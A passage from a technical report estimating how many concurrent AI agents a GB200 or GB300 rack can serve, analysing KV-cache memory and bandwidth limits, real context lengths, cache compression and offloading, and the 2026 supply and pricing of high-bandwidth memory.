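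| 1,000,000 tokens | 35 GB | 370 | 130 | 410 |

These numbers depend on the following assumptions:

- The rack holds one set of weights at half a byte each and uses all the remaining memory for caches. A real system also needs some working space.
- The cache uses one byte per number. With two bytes, every count would halve.
- Copies share no text, and every cache stays in HBM in full. (The next section deals with ways around this.)
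- All copies have equally long contexts. For the bandwidth ceiling, they also all write at the same time, at 35 tokens per second.
- Passes have no fixed delay. The 5 milliseconds that Epoch AI fitted would lower the two bandwidth ceilings at 128,000 tokens to about 800 and 3,000.
- Arithmetic is never the limit, which means that copies only write and don't process new input.
- The model accepts a million tokens. Kimi K2.6 itself stops at 256,000, so the last row describes a hypothetical version of it.

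Whether memory capacity or bandwidth limits the number of copies depends on how fast the copies write, and hardly at all on how long their contexts are. At 30% of its listed bandwidth, the rack takes 78 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, so with full memory it can make about 13 passes per second. The rack therefore runs out of capacity first if copies can write more slowly than 13 tokens per second, and bandwidth first if they have to write faster. Speculative decoding raises this crossover to about 39 tokens per second, so at 35 tokens per second capacity is the tighter limit for a provider that uses it and bandwidth is for one that doesn't. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB of memory at the same bandwidth, which lowers the crossovers to about 8 and 25 tokens per second, so at 35 tokens per second bandwidth is the tighter limit with or without speculative decoding.

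The weakest assumption here is that chips reach 30% of their listed bandwidth. Erdil (2025) assumed 75%, and with that value the bandwidth ceiling at 128,000 tokens would be about 2,600 copies even without speculative decoding. The capacity ceiling doesn't depend on this percentage.

### How close real systems come

Both memory ceilings leave out arithmetic, which matters most when copies have a lot of new text to read. At 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI's calibrated estimate for the rack is 400,000 tokens per second, enough for about 11,400 copies at 35 tokens per second each. That is fewer than either ceiling allows, because the estimate includes processing the prompts.

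At 128,000 tokens the difference is larger. Epoch AI estimates that the world's 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks could produce 500 million tokens per second, or roughly 10,000 per rack, which is enough for about 300 copies at 35 tokens per second each. The estimate assumes no saved caches, so a rack has to process 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 tokens of output. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions of real work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In those sessions, the models processed 2.34 billion tokens of uncached input and wrote 187 million tokens, a ratio of 12.5 to 1. That is about a tenth of the ratio Epoch AI assumed for long contexts, so the number of agents a rack can run is probably between 300 and the memory ceilings.

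*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) directly measures how many agents a machine can run at once, though with somewhat shorter contexts. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the machine misses a target for speed or response time. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GPU on the GB300 rack, or about 4,100 in total, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing at 30 tokens per second and an average input of about 27,000 tokens. For Kimi K2.6 at the same speed and context length, the method above gives a bandwidth ceiling of about 5,500 copies without speculative decoding and 18,000 with it.

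The comparison is rough because DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more weights and a different cache, and because NVIDIA tuned the configuration. The speed target is also not entirely clear, since Artificial Analysis lists its lowest tier at 20 tokens per second, not 30. Even so, a well-tuned rack with a few thousand agents is below both ceilings, as it should be if they are upper limits.

### Context length against the number of copies

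Each copy needs memory for its own cache and its share of the weights. *AgentPerfBench* (Lau, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum of the two to compare the memory needs of different workloads. On a rack that runs only ten copies of Kimi K2.6, each copy's share of the weights is 50 GB, so doubling the context from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens raises the total per copy only from 54.5 to 59 GB. With a thousand copies, the share falls to 0.5 GB, and doubling the context raises the total from 5 to 9.5 GB.

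The caches take up more memory than the weights once all copies together hold more than 14 million tokens, or about 110 copies at 128,000 tokens each. Beyond that, doubling the context length of every copy nearly halves the number of copies that fit. The GB200 rack has room for about 370 million tokens of context, which the operator can divide among copies in any way. One copy with a million tokens takes the place of 8 copies with 128,000 tokens or 125 copies with 8,000. The same trade applies to bandwidth, which limits the rack to about 126 million tokens of context in total at 35 tokens per second and one token per pass.

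Smaller machines reach the limit much sooner. Lau and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on two H100s with a combined 160 GB of memory. The weights fill 140 GB, so the remaining 20 GB can hold about 61,000 tokens. Six coding agents with 10,000 tokens each would nearly fill that space, which could instead hold over a hundred short chats.

A long context also slows down other copies in the same batch, because they all have to wait until the chips have processed every cache. Chang and colleagues measured 8.0 milliseconds per token for a request with 10,000 tokens of context running alone. This rose to 11.1 milliseconds when the batch included another request with 128,000 tokens of context, and to 14.4 milliseconds with two such requests, an increase of 80% over running alone.

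### Context lengths in real workloads

The number of copies that fit therefore depends on how long contexts are in practice, and the available measurements of context length differ by a factor of thirty. The last column of the table shows how many copies of Kimi K2.6 would fit on a GB200 rack at the typical context length in each row. The first row uses data obtained through Epoch AI from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models.

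| Workload | Typical context (tokens) | Longest contexts (tokens) | Copies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of requests on OpenRouter (Epoch AI) | 6,000 (mean) | not given | 61,000 |
| Coding agents on SWE-Bench tasks (Lau and colleagues) | 10,000 (median) | 120,000 | 37,000 |
| Recorded coding sessions (Artificial Analysis) | 27,000 (mean) | 131,000 | 14,000 |
| Codex in daily use (Zhu and colleagues) | 117,000 (mean) | 231,000 (99th percentile) | 3,100 |
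| Claude Code in daily use (Zhu and colleagues) | 194,000 (mean) | 918,000 (99th percentile) | 1,900 |

The median Claude Code context is only 126,000 tokens. The mean matters more for capacity, because a few very long contexts take up as much memory as many ordinary ones.

Benchmarks such as SWE-Bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, produce much shorter contexts than daily use. Zhu and colleagues point out that a benchmark task is usually a single request, whereas developers on real projects keep making requests in the same session, so the history keeps growing. In their data, steps that lengthen the context add about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average, or some 60 MB of cache on Kimi K2.6. Only about one session in ten became so long that the agent had to replace its history with a summary.

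At each step, the agents generate few tokens compared with the number they hold in memory. The median step in Zhu and colleagues' data read back 119,000 cached tokens, added 875 new ones and produced 214. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* gives a similar median output of about 150 tokens. In one production session that Chang and colleagues examined, the model's 261st step had a context of 166,721 tokens and produced 151 tokens.

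However, figures based on the longest context in a session overstate how much memory agents need. Chen and colleagues found that contexts grow at a roughly constant rate over a session, so an agent that starts with almost nothing and ends at 120,000 tokens holds about 60,000 on average. A provider serving many sessions at different stages can therefore run about twice as many as it could if every session were at its final length.

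The evidence on daily use is also narrow, because Zhu and colleagues collected the sessions from 43 developers in their own research circle, who mostly build and test computer systems. Agents that answer customers' emails or fill in forms may need much less context. For long coding work, though, a context of 128,000 tokens looks ordinary.

### What counts as a concurrent agent

It isn't always obvious how many agents a machine is running. One developer may have an agent open that has written nothing for ten minutes, while another may give one instruction that sets a dozen models to work. In such cases, we can separately count the contexts held in memory, which are limited by its capacity, and the copies that are writing, which are limited by bandwidth.

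While an agent waits for a test suite to finish, its cache stays in memory but the chips don't read it, so the agent uses as much capacity as before and no bandwidth. It is a paused copy, and becomes an active one when the result arrives and the model continues. Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026), in *CacheWise*, also distinguish queued sessions, which are ready to continue but have to wait because the memory is full. A machine with many queued sessions has more agents than it can run, and these sessions add to the number open without adding to the work done.

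Suppose a hundred agents work from the same 100,000-token manual, and each has added 5,000 tokens of its own. On Kimi K2.6, separate caches would take up 369 GB. Storing the manual once cuts the total to 21 GB, about as much as six separate agents would need. The agents still count as a hundred copies because each writes its own text, but the capacity ceiling for them is far higher than in the table. The bandwidth ceiling rises only if the software can also read the manual once for the whole group.

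Agents in real workloads seldom share that much. The system can share a cache only if the text is identical from the first token. On SWE-Bench, Chen and colleagues found that sessions had about 3,700 tokens in common, nearly all of them instructions and tool descriptions. The private caches of six sessions took up more memory than the shared text that accounted for 90% of the reuse between sessions.

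An agent that uses sub-agents looks like one agent to the user but can need memory for several at once. Chen and colleagues recorded Open Deep Research, a program in which a supervising model hands out questions to several researcher models that work in parallel. A task involved about 40 calls to the model, spread over roughly 33 separate contexts with little more than one call each. Memory use at a given moment depends on how many of these contexts are in memory. Most are short, and the supervisor is paused until the researchers answer. The contexts can't share much memory, because the program puts the same research brief after different opening text in different contexts.

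To estimate how many AI workers some hardware can run, it is therefore more useful to count copies than the agents that users see, and active copies need to be counted separately from paused ones. Artificial Analysis' benchmark, for example, counts an agent for its whole session, but few agents pause for long because the simulated tools usually answer within about a second. If users took breaks, the same rack could keep many more sessions open without producing any more text.

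### How long agents wait

Real agents spend most of their time paused. Chang and colleagues analysed 35,037 sessions from one day of a coding agent's commercial use. The median session was running a model or a tool for only 20% of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. Tiwari and colleagues recorded Claude Code sessions in their laboratory. The median session lasted 36 minutes, and the longest ones lasted more than two and a half hours.

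Agents spend most of their time waiting for people. In Zhu and colleagues' data, human pauses made up 92% of the total time and writing by the model about 3%. The 92% is inflated because some developers left sessions open overnight. With each pause capped at an hour, people still accounted for 64% of the time, tools for 21% and the model for 15%.

Autonomous agents don't have to wait for people, but they still wait for tools. Tools took about 60% of the time between a user's request and the final answer. The typical tool call finished in 0.3 seconds, but the 4% of calls that lasted longer than a minute made up 85% of total tool time. If a rack runs many autonomous agents doing similar work, more than half of them are therefore likely to be paused at any moment. The share varies a lot with the task. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 open sessions and found that paused ones held 27% of the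 private cache for a set of benchmark agents, 73% for the coding sessions from Zhu and colleagues, and 96% for ordinary chats.

The number of paused copies a provider has to hold depends on how long it keeps an idle cache before deleting it. Zhu and colleagues calculated this number for different time limits. The table applies their ratios to Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, with 128,000 tokens per copy and 35 tokens per second. The third column shows the share of input tokens that the system would find in the cache. The last two columns show how many copies can be active at once when the paused ones also take up memory.

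| Time limit | Paused copies per active copy | Input found in cache | Active copies, 1 token per pass | Active copies, 3 tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.74 | 85% | 990 | 1,650 |
| 5 minutes | 1.9 | 94% | 990 | 990 |
| 1 hour | 5.1 | 99% | 470 | 470 |

With a five-minute limit, about 1,000 active and 1,900 paused copies fill the memory and, without speculative decoding, happen to use up the bandwidth too. With a one-hour limit, paused copies take up five sixths of the memory available for caches, so the rack runs half as many active copies. Speculative decoding doesn't change that number, because the rack has run out of memory capacity.

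Deleting idle caches quickly also has a drawback. The system that Chang and colleagues studied deleted them after five minutes, and 59% of sessions lost their cache at least once. A session without a cache uses no HBM while it waits, so HBM doesn't limit how many such sessions can exist as stored text. But when the user comes back, the rack has to process the entire history again before the agent can write its next token.

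## Ways to shrink, share or move an agent's context

The memory ceilings so far assume that every copy keeps its whole cache in HBM and shares none of it. Singh extends the basic size formula with the factors that software can change:

memory used = cache size × *r* × (1 + φ) / σ

Here *r* is the share of tokens whose entries the system keeps, φ is the memory wasted by poor allocation, and σ is the average number of copies that share an entry. A 2-bit cache that keeps half the tokens and is shared by four copies uses 1/64 as much memory as full, unshared 16-bit caches. The savings multiply, but quality losses combine less predictably, so a provider has to test each combination. An operator can also move a cache to slower memory, which leaves its size unchanged.

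### Storing less per token

Multi-query attention gives all heads in a layer one shared set of keys and values, which divides the cache by the number of heads but lowers quality somewhat. In grouped-query attention, each small group of heads shares a set, and Patel and Singh report that this keeps most of the quality. Llama 2 13B doesn't share keys and values, and it needs 0.82 MB of cache per token. Llama 3 70B has five times as many weights but uses grouped-query attention and needs 0.33 MB.

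Multi-head latent attention, the design in Kimi K2.6, stores only one compressed vector **c** per token and layer. Each head has a matrix *U* that turns **c** into that head's key. Rebuilding every earlier key for each new token would waste a lot of arithmetic, but the model can avoid it by regrouping the multiplication:

**q** · (*U***c**) = (*U*ᵀ**q**) · **c**

The system multiplies the new query **q** by *U*ᵀ once and compares the result directly with the cached vectors. For values, it adds up the compressed vectors, weighted by attention, and then expands only the sum.

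Each comparison takes more multiplications than before, because **c** is longer than a single head's key. *KV-LTM* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for assistants, gives the dimensions for the small model DeepSeek-V2-Lite. An ordinary head would use 192 numbers per key and 128 per value, or 320 multiplications for each cached token. Working directly on the compressed vector takes 576 for the comparison and 512 for the sum, or 3.4 times as many in total. The memory saving also depends on the software, because a program that stores this model's expanded keys and values needs 8.9 times as much memory as one that stores the compressed vectors.

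The extra arithmetic adds little time as long as the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory. In DeepSeek-V2, 128 heads share the same 576 numbers, so at 16 bits the chip performs about 240 operations for each byte of cache it reads. For Llama 3 70B it performs 8 operations per byte, and an H100 reaches its arithmetic limit at 295. Latent attention therefore uses most of the spare arithmetic capacity in decode, which helps explain why models with compressed caches become compute-bound at fairly short contexts. Patel and Singh say the quality of latent attention matches or exceeds that of the original design.

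Storing each number in fewer bits works with any of these designs. It is difficult mainly because a few positions in the key vectors hold much larger values than the rest, so rounding everything on one scale wipes out the small values. Singh describes two methods that deal with this. KIVI gives each position in the keys its own scale and keeps the most recent tokens at full precision, so it can store the rest in 2 bits. KVQuant stores the largest values separately. At 3 bits it worsens perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.1, while the loss at 2 bits depends on the task.

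Shrinking the cache frees a proportional amount of memory but doesn't always speed up decode much. For Llama 3 70B with 128,000 tokens of context, Singh calculates that a 2-bit cache makes decode at most 1.25 times as fast for a single sequence, because the chip still has to read all the weights. In a batch of 32 such sequences, decode is up to 4.8 times as fast because caches account for most of the reading.

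DeepSeek trained a recent model to work with a 4-bit cache, according to its report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). During the last stage of training, DeepSeek rounded the cache as it would be rounded in use, so the model could adapt to the errors. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each number takes 4.5 bits in total, a little over half as much as in an 8-bit cache. DeepSeek calls the loss of quality marginal. It kept 8 bits for the most recent tokens, which proved more sensitive to rounding.

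### Keeping fewer tokens, or only reading fewer

With a sliding window, a layer attends only to the most recent tokens, such as the last 128, and the system deletes older cache entries. The cache stops growing, but earlier text can affect the output only indirectly, through information passed from layer to layer. StreamingLLM, which Singh covers, also keeps the first few tokens and can process millions of tokens in fixed memory, but it can't look up anything from the deleted middle.

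Other methods choose which tokens to delete. SnapKV keeps about a quarter of them, those that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt, and its average benchmark scores nearly match those of the full cache. But averages can hide sudden failures. Singh notes that deletion is irreversible and that accuracy drops abruptly on tasks where the answer may be anywhere in the text. A coding agent faces this problem when it needs the exact name of a function it saw 100,000 tokens earlier.

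Sparse attention keeps every entry but reads only some of them, which avoids the risk of deleting something important. For each new token, a small component called an indexer scores the earlier entries, and the model attends only to those with the highest scores. This saves bandwidth and arithmetic but no capacity, because every entry must be kept in case a later token needs it. The indexer may also select the wrong entries. According to *HySparse2* (2026), choosing whole blocks of tokens is clearly less accurate on long agent tasks than choosing individual tokens.

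Sparse attention saves capacity only when combined with compression. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) use two kinds of layer. One merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one, using learned weights, and reads only the best-scoring merged entries (1,024 of them in V4-Pro, the larger model). The other merges the entries of every 128 tokens into one and reads all the merged entries. Both keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's and about 2% the size of a typical grouped-query model's. Such a model with V4-Pro's 61 layers would need 250 kB per token, so V4-Pro needs about 5 kB.

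That is hard to reconcile with the measurement of up to 11 GB for one Claude Code session on DeepSeek-V4, since at 5 kB per token even a million tokens should take only 5 GB. The software may have kept uncompressed entries for the whole history instead of only for recent tokens. DeepSeek says these entries are eight times the size of the compressed cache, so 11 GB would then correspond to about 240,000 tokens.

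V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, also shares cache entries between layers. Only four of its 40 layers produce long-range entries, and the others reuse them. Three of the four merge each pair of tokens into one entry and the fourth stores one entry per token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 288 bytes plus 68 bytes for the indexer, so each token takes 890 bytes. A 128,000-token context takes 0.11 GB, compared with 4.5 GB on Kimi K2.6.

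Sparse attention reduces the amount of data read more than the amount stored. At a million tokens, V4.1-Flash stores 890 MB. For each new token, it has to scan the indexer's part of the cache, about 170 MB, and then read little more than 10 MB of other entries, so it reads about a fifth of what it stores.

### Scores on long-context tests

DeepSeek tested V4-Pro with a million tokens of context on MRCR, which measures whether a model can find particular passages, and on CorpusQA, which is closer to real document work.

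| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

V4-Pro's retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. The table shows that a model with a very small cache could outperform a leading closed model of its time on long texts. It can't show how much of the gap to Claude is due to compression, because the closed models differ in many other ways.

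V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, another long-context test, before its final stages of training. The older V4-Flash, whose cache is four times as large, scored 44.7, and V4-Pro scored 51.5. V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many weights as V4-Flash and trained on more text, which could have made up for any loss from the additional compression. DeepSeek warns that errors in selecting entries may reduce quality in cases it hasn't tested.

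### Layers with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size matrix. In Kimi Delta Attention, a recent version, the layer uses each new token's key to look up what the matrix already holds for that key. It then writes the difference between this and the token's new value into the matrix. Older information fades at a rate the model sets separately for each row.

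A fixed-size matrix can't hold every detail of a text that keeps growing, so most designs combine linear-attention layers with full-attention layers, often three to one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes one such hybrid, reports that Kimi Delta Attention scored 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics than an earlier kind of linear attention. This comparison doesn't measure how much a model loses by giving up full attention in three quarters of its layers.

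The largest open example is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and accepts a million tokens. Moonshot announced it in July 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Only 24 of its 93 layers have a cache that grows with the context. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that the cache for a million tokens takes up about 24 GiB, a 107-fold reduction from the 2.5 TiB that a conventional model of the same depth and width would need. Linear attention accounts for only about a factor of four. The rest comes from the assumption that those 24 layers use latent attention with 512 numbers per token, a figure that Moonshot hasn't published.

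A hybrid with grouped-query attention saves less. Qwen3.6-27B has full attention in 16 of its 64 layers, and *Minima-KV* (2026) calculates that it needs 32,768 bytes of KV cache per token at 8 bits. That is almost as much as for Kimi K2.6, which has no linear-attention layers and 37 times as many weights.

The fixed matrices also take up memory from the first token. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) finds that in the small Qwen3.5-4B, they are larger than the cache until the context reaches about 768 tokens. For Kimi K3, the estimated threshold is around 8,000 tokens. Short chats therefore gain little from this design, while agents with 100,000 tokens or more gain nearly the full factor of four.

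### Sharing memory between copies

Early serving systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory for the longest text each request might produce. According to Singh, this left 60 to 80% of the cache memory unused. PagedAttention divides the memory into small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which copy. A copy gets a new block only when it has filled the last one, so less than 4% of the memory is wasted. Paging doesn't change the output and is now standard. The ceilings in the previous section already assume no waste, so paging brings real systems closer to those ceilings without raising them.

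The table also lets several requests point to the same block. If two requests begin with the same text, the system stores that prefix once and skips its prefill for the second request. When a request needs to change a shared block, it gets its own copy. RadixAttention arranges stored prefixes in a tree to find the longest match quickly.

How much this saves depends on how much context the agents have in common. The 3,700 tokens that sessions shared on SWE-Bench would be 3% of a 128,000-token context. The saving is much larger when one agent splits into several. DeepSeek's agent software can start helper agents with a copy of the lead agent's history. If the lead has 100,000 tokens and ten helpers each add 20,000, the helpers' caches on Kimi K2.6 would take up 42 GB if stored separately, but about 11 GB if they shared the lead's history.

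CacheBlend also works for documents that appear at different places in different prompts, where ordinary sharing fails. It reuses the cache computed separately for each document, then recomputes a small selection of tokens to account for connections between documents. Unlike ordinary sharing, this only approximates the result of a full computation.

### Parking paused contexts in slower memory

A paused copy doesn't need its cache in HBM, so the system can move the cache to the server's ordinary DRAM or to flash and bring it back when the copy continues. It can't leave the cache there during decode, when the copy reads it for every token. A standard PCIe connection between processor and GPU carries about 64 GB/s, so reading Kimi K2.6's cache for 128,000 tokens takes 70 milliseconds. That would limit the copy to 14 tokens per second and keep the connection fully occupied.

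Reloading the cache once after a pause is much cheaper than recomputing it. Epoch AI's estimate for long requests implies that a rack of 72 GPUs needs about 0.1 seconds to process 128,000 tokens, or 7 seconds of one GPU's time. At $4 per GPU-hour, that costs a little under one cent. The reload takes 70 milliseconds on one connection and needs almost no arithmetic, so the GPU can keep serving other copies. From a flash card at 4 GB/s, the reload takes about 1.1 seconds. A user returning after ten minutes would hardly notice that delay, but it is long for an agent whose tools mostly answer in under a second. Operators can shorten it by spreading the cache over several cards.

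Parking idle caches outside HBM lets a GB200 rack run more than twice as many active copies of Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens each. If the provider keeps idle caches in HBM for an hour, the rack has room for only 470 active copies, as calculated earlier. If it parks them elsewhere, the rack can run 990, its bandwidth ceiling without speculative decoding. There would then be about 5,000 paused copies, whose caches need 23 TB. The rack's 36 Grace processors have up to 17 TB of DRAM in total, so about a quarter of the paused caches would have to go to flash.

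DeepSeek keeps the long-range caches of V4.1-Flash on flash drives for at least 72 hours. This is affordable because the caches are small. A 4 TB card holds about 36,000 V4.1-Flash contexts of 128,000 tokens, compared with 900 for Kimi K2.6. Reloading one V4.1-Flash context at the same 4 GB/s takes about 30 milliseconds.

The uncompressed entries for the last 128 tokens took up almost half of the stored cache in V4, although sessions reused them only within minutes. V4.1-Flash therefore keeps them briefly in DRAM and recomputes them if they are gone. Recomputing them exactly would mean reprocessing 128 tokens for each layer, or 5,120 in total. DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128 tokens, which gives a slightly different result but had a negligible effect on quality in its tests. Together with the smaller long-range cache, this approach cuts storage to an eighth of what V4-Flash needs.

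### Summarising old context

An agent can also shorten the text itself by replacing its history with a summary. Replacing 128,000 tokens with 5,000 would shrink the cache on Kimi K2.6 from 4.5 GB to 0.18 GB. The model has to write the summary and process it as new input. Any detail the summary leaves out is lost unless the agent can find it again, for example by reopening a file.

A cruder version discards the old context. DeepSeek did this when it tested V4-Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and the model solved 83.4% of the tasks. This approach may suit searches because an agent can often repeat them.

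There is little direct evidence on how much summarising harms performance in longer work, but two of DeepSeek's findings suggest that the loss can matter. In an evaluation of office tasks, V4-Pro was relatively weak at condensing long inputs into short summaries. When DeepSeek raised V4.1-Flash's maximum context to a million tokens during training, results on very long tasks such as Terminal-Bench 3.0 kept improving. The longer context may explain only part of that gain, because the model was also still learning from additional training.

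### Cache size across open models

The table compares five open models. The last column shows how many 128,000-token contexts would fit in 12.9 TB, the memory left on a GB200 rack after loading Kimi K2.6. Larger models would leave somewhat less memory. The Kimi K3 row uses the assumptions above, and the V4-Pro row uses DeepSeek's rounded percentage.

| Model | Main ways of saving memory | Bits per number | Bytes per token | Contexts that fit |
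|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | grouped-query attention | 16 | 327,680 | 310 |
| Kimi K2.6 | latent attention | 8 | 35,136 | 2,900 |
| Kimi K3 | latent attention in a quarter of the layers, linear attention in the rest | 16 | about 24,600 | 3,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | merged tokens | mostly 8 | about 5,000 | 20,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | merged tokens, entries shared between layers | 4.5 | 890 | 110,000 |

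The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 370. Lower precision accounts for a factor of 3.6, and the model's design accounts for the remaining factor of about 100. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares 15 designs at 16 bits and finds a similarly wide range, with a factor of 160 between Llama 3.1 70B and the small hybrid Jet-Nemotron-2B. Where the large closed models fall in this range isn't public.

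With caches this small, memory capacity may no longer limit the number of agents. In the benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a GB300 rack ran about 4,100 agents on V4-Pro with an average input of 27,000 tokens. At 5 kB per token, the rack's memory has room for nearly 150,000 contexts of that length, or about 16,000 if the software also stores all the uncompressed entries. The rack must therefore have reached another limit first, most likely the arithmetic for new input or the time per pass.

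## The supply of high-bandwidth memory

Smaller caches let a rack hold more contexts, but each additional rack still needs terabytes of HBM to store and read the weights. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's HBM. In late 2026, customers want much more of it than the three companies can produce.

### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM uses the same kind of memory cell as the ordinary DRAM in a laptop. It is faster because far more wires connect it to the processor. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) puts the number at over a thousand for one stack of the HBM3E generation. With so many wires, each can run at a fairly modest speed. An ordinary circuit board has no room for such dense wiring, so the stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer connections.

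HBM can use only two of the processor's four edges, because the other two carry connections to the rest of the machine. To fit more memory into that space, manufacturers build upwards:

1. They make a DRAM wafer, etch holes through it and fill the holes with metal. These through-silicon vias will carry power and data between the layers.
2. They grind the wafer thin enough to expose the vias and add metal bumps to both sides.
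3. They cut the wafer into individual chips, called dies, and bond 8 or 12 of them on top of a base die that handles communication with the processor. The vias are only about 40 micrometres apart, so each die has to land within a few micrometres of the right place.
4. A packaging plant mounts the finished stacks and the processor on the interposer.

The vias in HBM take up area that could otherwise hold data. SK Hynix's DDR4, an ordinary type of DRAM, stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, and its HBM3 stores 0.16. A gigabyte therefore takes about 27 square millimetres of silicon in DDR4 and 50 in HBM3.

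Manufacturers also lose more of their output. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of stacks with eight DRAM dies and 89% of stacks with twelve survive bonding. Patel and colleagues think that defects in the wafers reduce yield even more than failed bonds do, partly because it is hard to deliver enough power to the upper layers.

HBM needs three to four times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). HBM's larger dies account for a factor of 1.85, and production losses probably account for most of the rest. The wafer capacity used for the 288 GB in one Rubin GPU could therefore have produced enough ordinary DRAM for 54 to 72 laptops with 16 GB each.

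A factory can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but it needs extra machines to make the vias, and those machines were the main bottleneck in 2025. HBM production also needs bonding machines, which few companies make. Until late 2024, SK Hynix bought all of its bonding machines from one Korean supplier, Hanmi. After SK Hynix ordered some from a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service teams from SK Hynix's factories in April 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that without them, HBM production there would have stopped within months, if not weeks. SK Hynix then placed a small order with Hanmi, and the teams returned.

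### Six generations of HBM

Ma and Patterson list the maximum bandwidth and capacity per stack for each generation of high-bandwidth memory. A gibibyte (GiB) is about 7% more than a gigabyte.

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack | Capacity per stack | NVIDIA GPU and number of stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 GB/s | 4 GiB | none |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 GB/s | 8 GiB | V100, 4 |
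| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 24 GiB | A100, 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 24 GiB | H100, 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GiB | B100, 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GiB | Rubin, 8 |

Bandwidth and capacity per stack have both grown 16-fold in 13 years. HBM4 gets its extra bandwidth by doubling the number of data connections from 1,024 to 2,048, and its standard speed per connection is lower than that of the fastest HBM3E. Products often stay well below the maximum capacity; Rubin's stacks, for example, hold 36 GB each.

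Between 2023 and 2025, the price of HBM rose 35%, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Ma and Patterson attribute this to taller stacks and denser dies, which are harder to make. From 2022 to 2025, the price of a gigabyte of DDR4 fell 46%. All memory prices then surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the two prices to keep diverging in the long run.

Manufacturers can't count on fitting much more data onto each wafer. DRAM dies used to quadruple in capacity every three to six years, but the step from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 to 32 gigabits is taking more than ten years. Making more memory therefore mostly requires more wafers, and eventually more factories.

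### Prices and contracts in late 2026

The market research firm TrendForce forecast in September that the average price of HBM would rise 121% in 2027, according to the Korean news report *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026). In November, TrendForce gave the prices behind the forecast, which were $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 and $3.70 in 2027. The table converts these prices into more familiar quantities.

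| | At the 2026 average | At the 2027 average |
|---|---|---|
| One gigabyte of HBM | $13.40 | $29.60 |
| 288 GB, as in one Rubin GPU | $3,850 | $8,520 |
| Cache for 128,000 tokens on Kimi K2.6 | $60 | $133 |

Part of the increase comes from a shift to newer products. TrendForce expects HBM4 to make up 51% of shipments in 2027, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. The forecast also implies higher prices for older generations. If they stayed at this year's average, HBM4 would have to cost about $5.65 per gigabit, above TrendForce's range, to bring the overall average to $3.70. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, had already reported in July that industry sources expected prices to more than double because of demand for Rubin, the higher cost of making HBM4, and long-term contracts that tie up DRAM capacity.

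The extra $4,700 per GPU adds little to the price of a token. Spread over four years of continuous use, it comes to about 13 cents an hour, while a GB200 chip costs around $4 an hour in the estimates above. Chip companies may add their own margin, but the shortage probably still limits AI companies more by restricting how many chips they can get than by raising the cost of the memory in each.

Spending on all kinds of memory is much larger. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027, when total capital spending rises by half. These figures imply that spending on memory would more than double and spending on everything else would fall by 9%. Such a fall seems unlikely while the companies are still building data centres, so the 68% may be too high.

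Many buyers have signed contracts years in advance. Samsung said in October that its HBM for 2027 was sold out, and SK Hynix said that customers had asked for more than twice what it could supply, according to The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026). The company has agreements with 14 customers, typically for five years, with prices that can move within an agreed range. The Korea Daily describes SK Hynix's production of DRAM and HBM as practically sold out through 2029.

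That description includes deals still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover somewhat more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Requests for twice the available supply may also overstate what customers need, since buyers who expect to get only part of an order have a reason to ask for more. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* mentions reports of hoarding by both street traders and large manufacturers.

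### Shorter stacks

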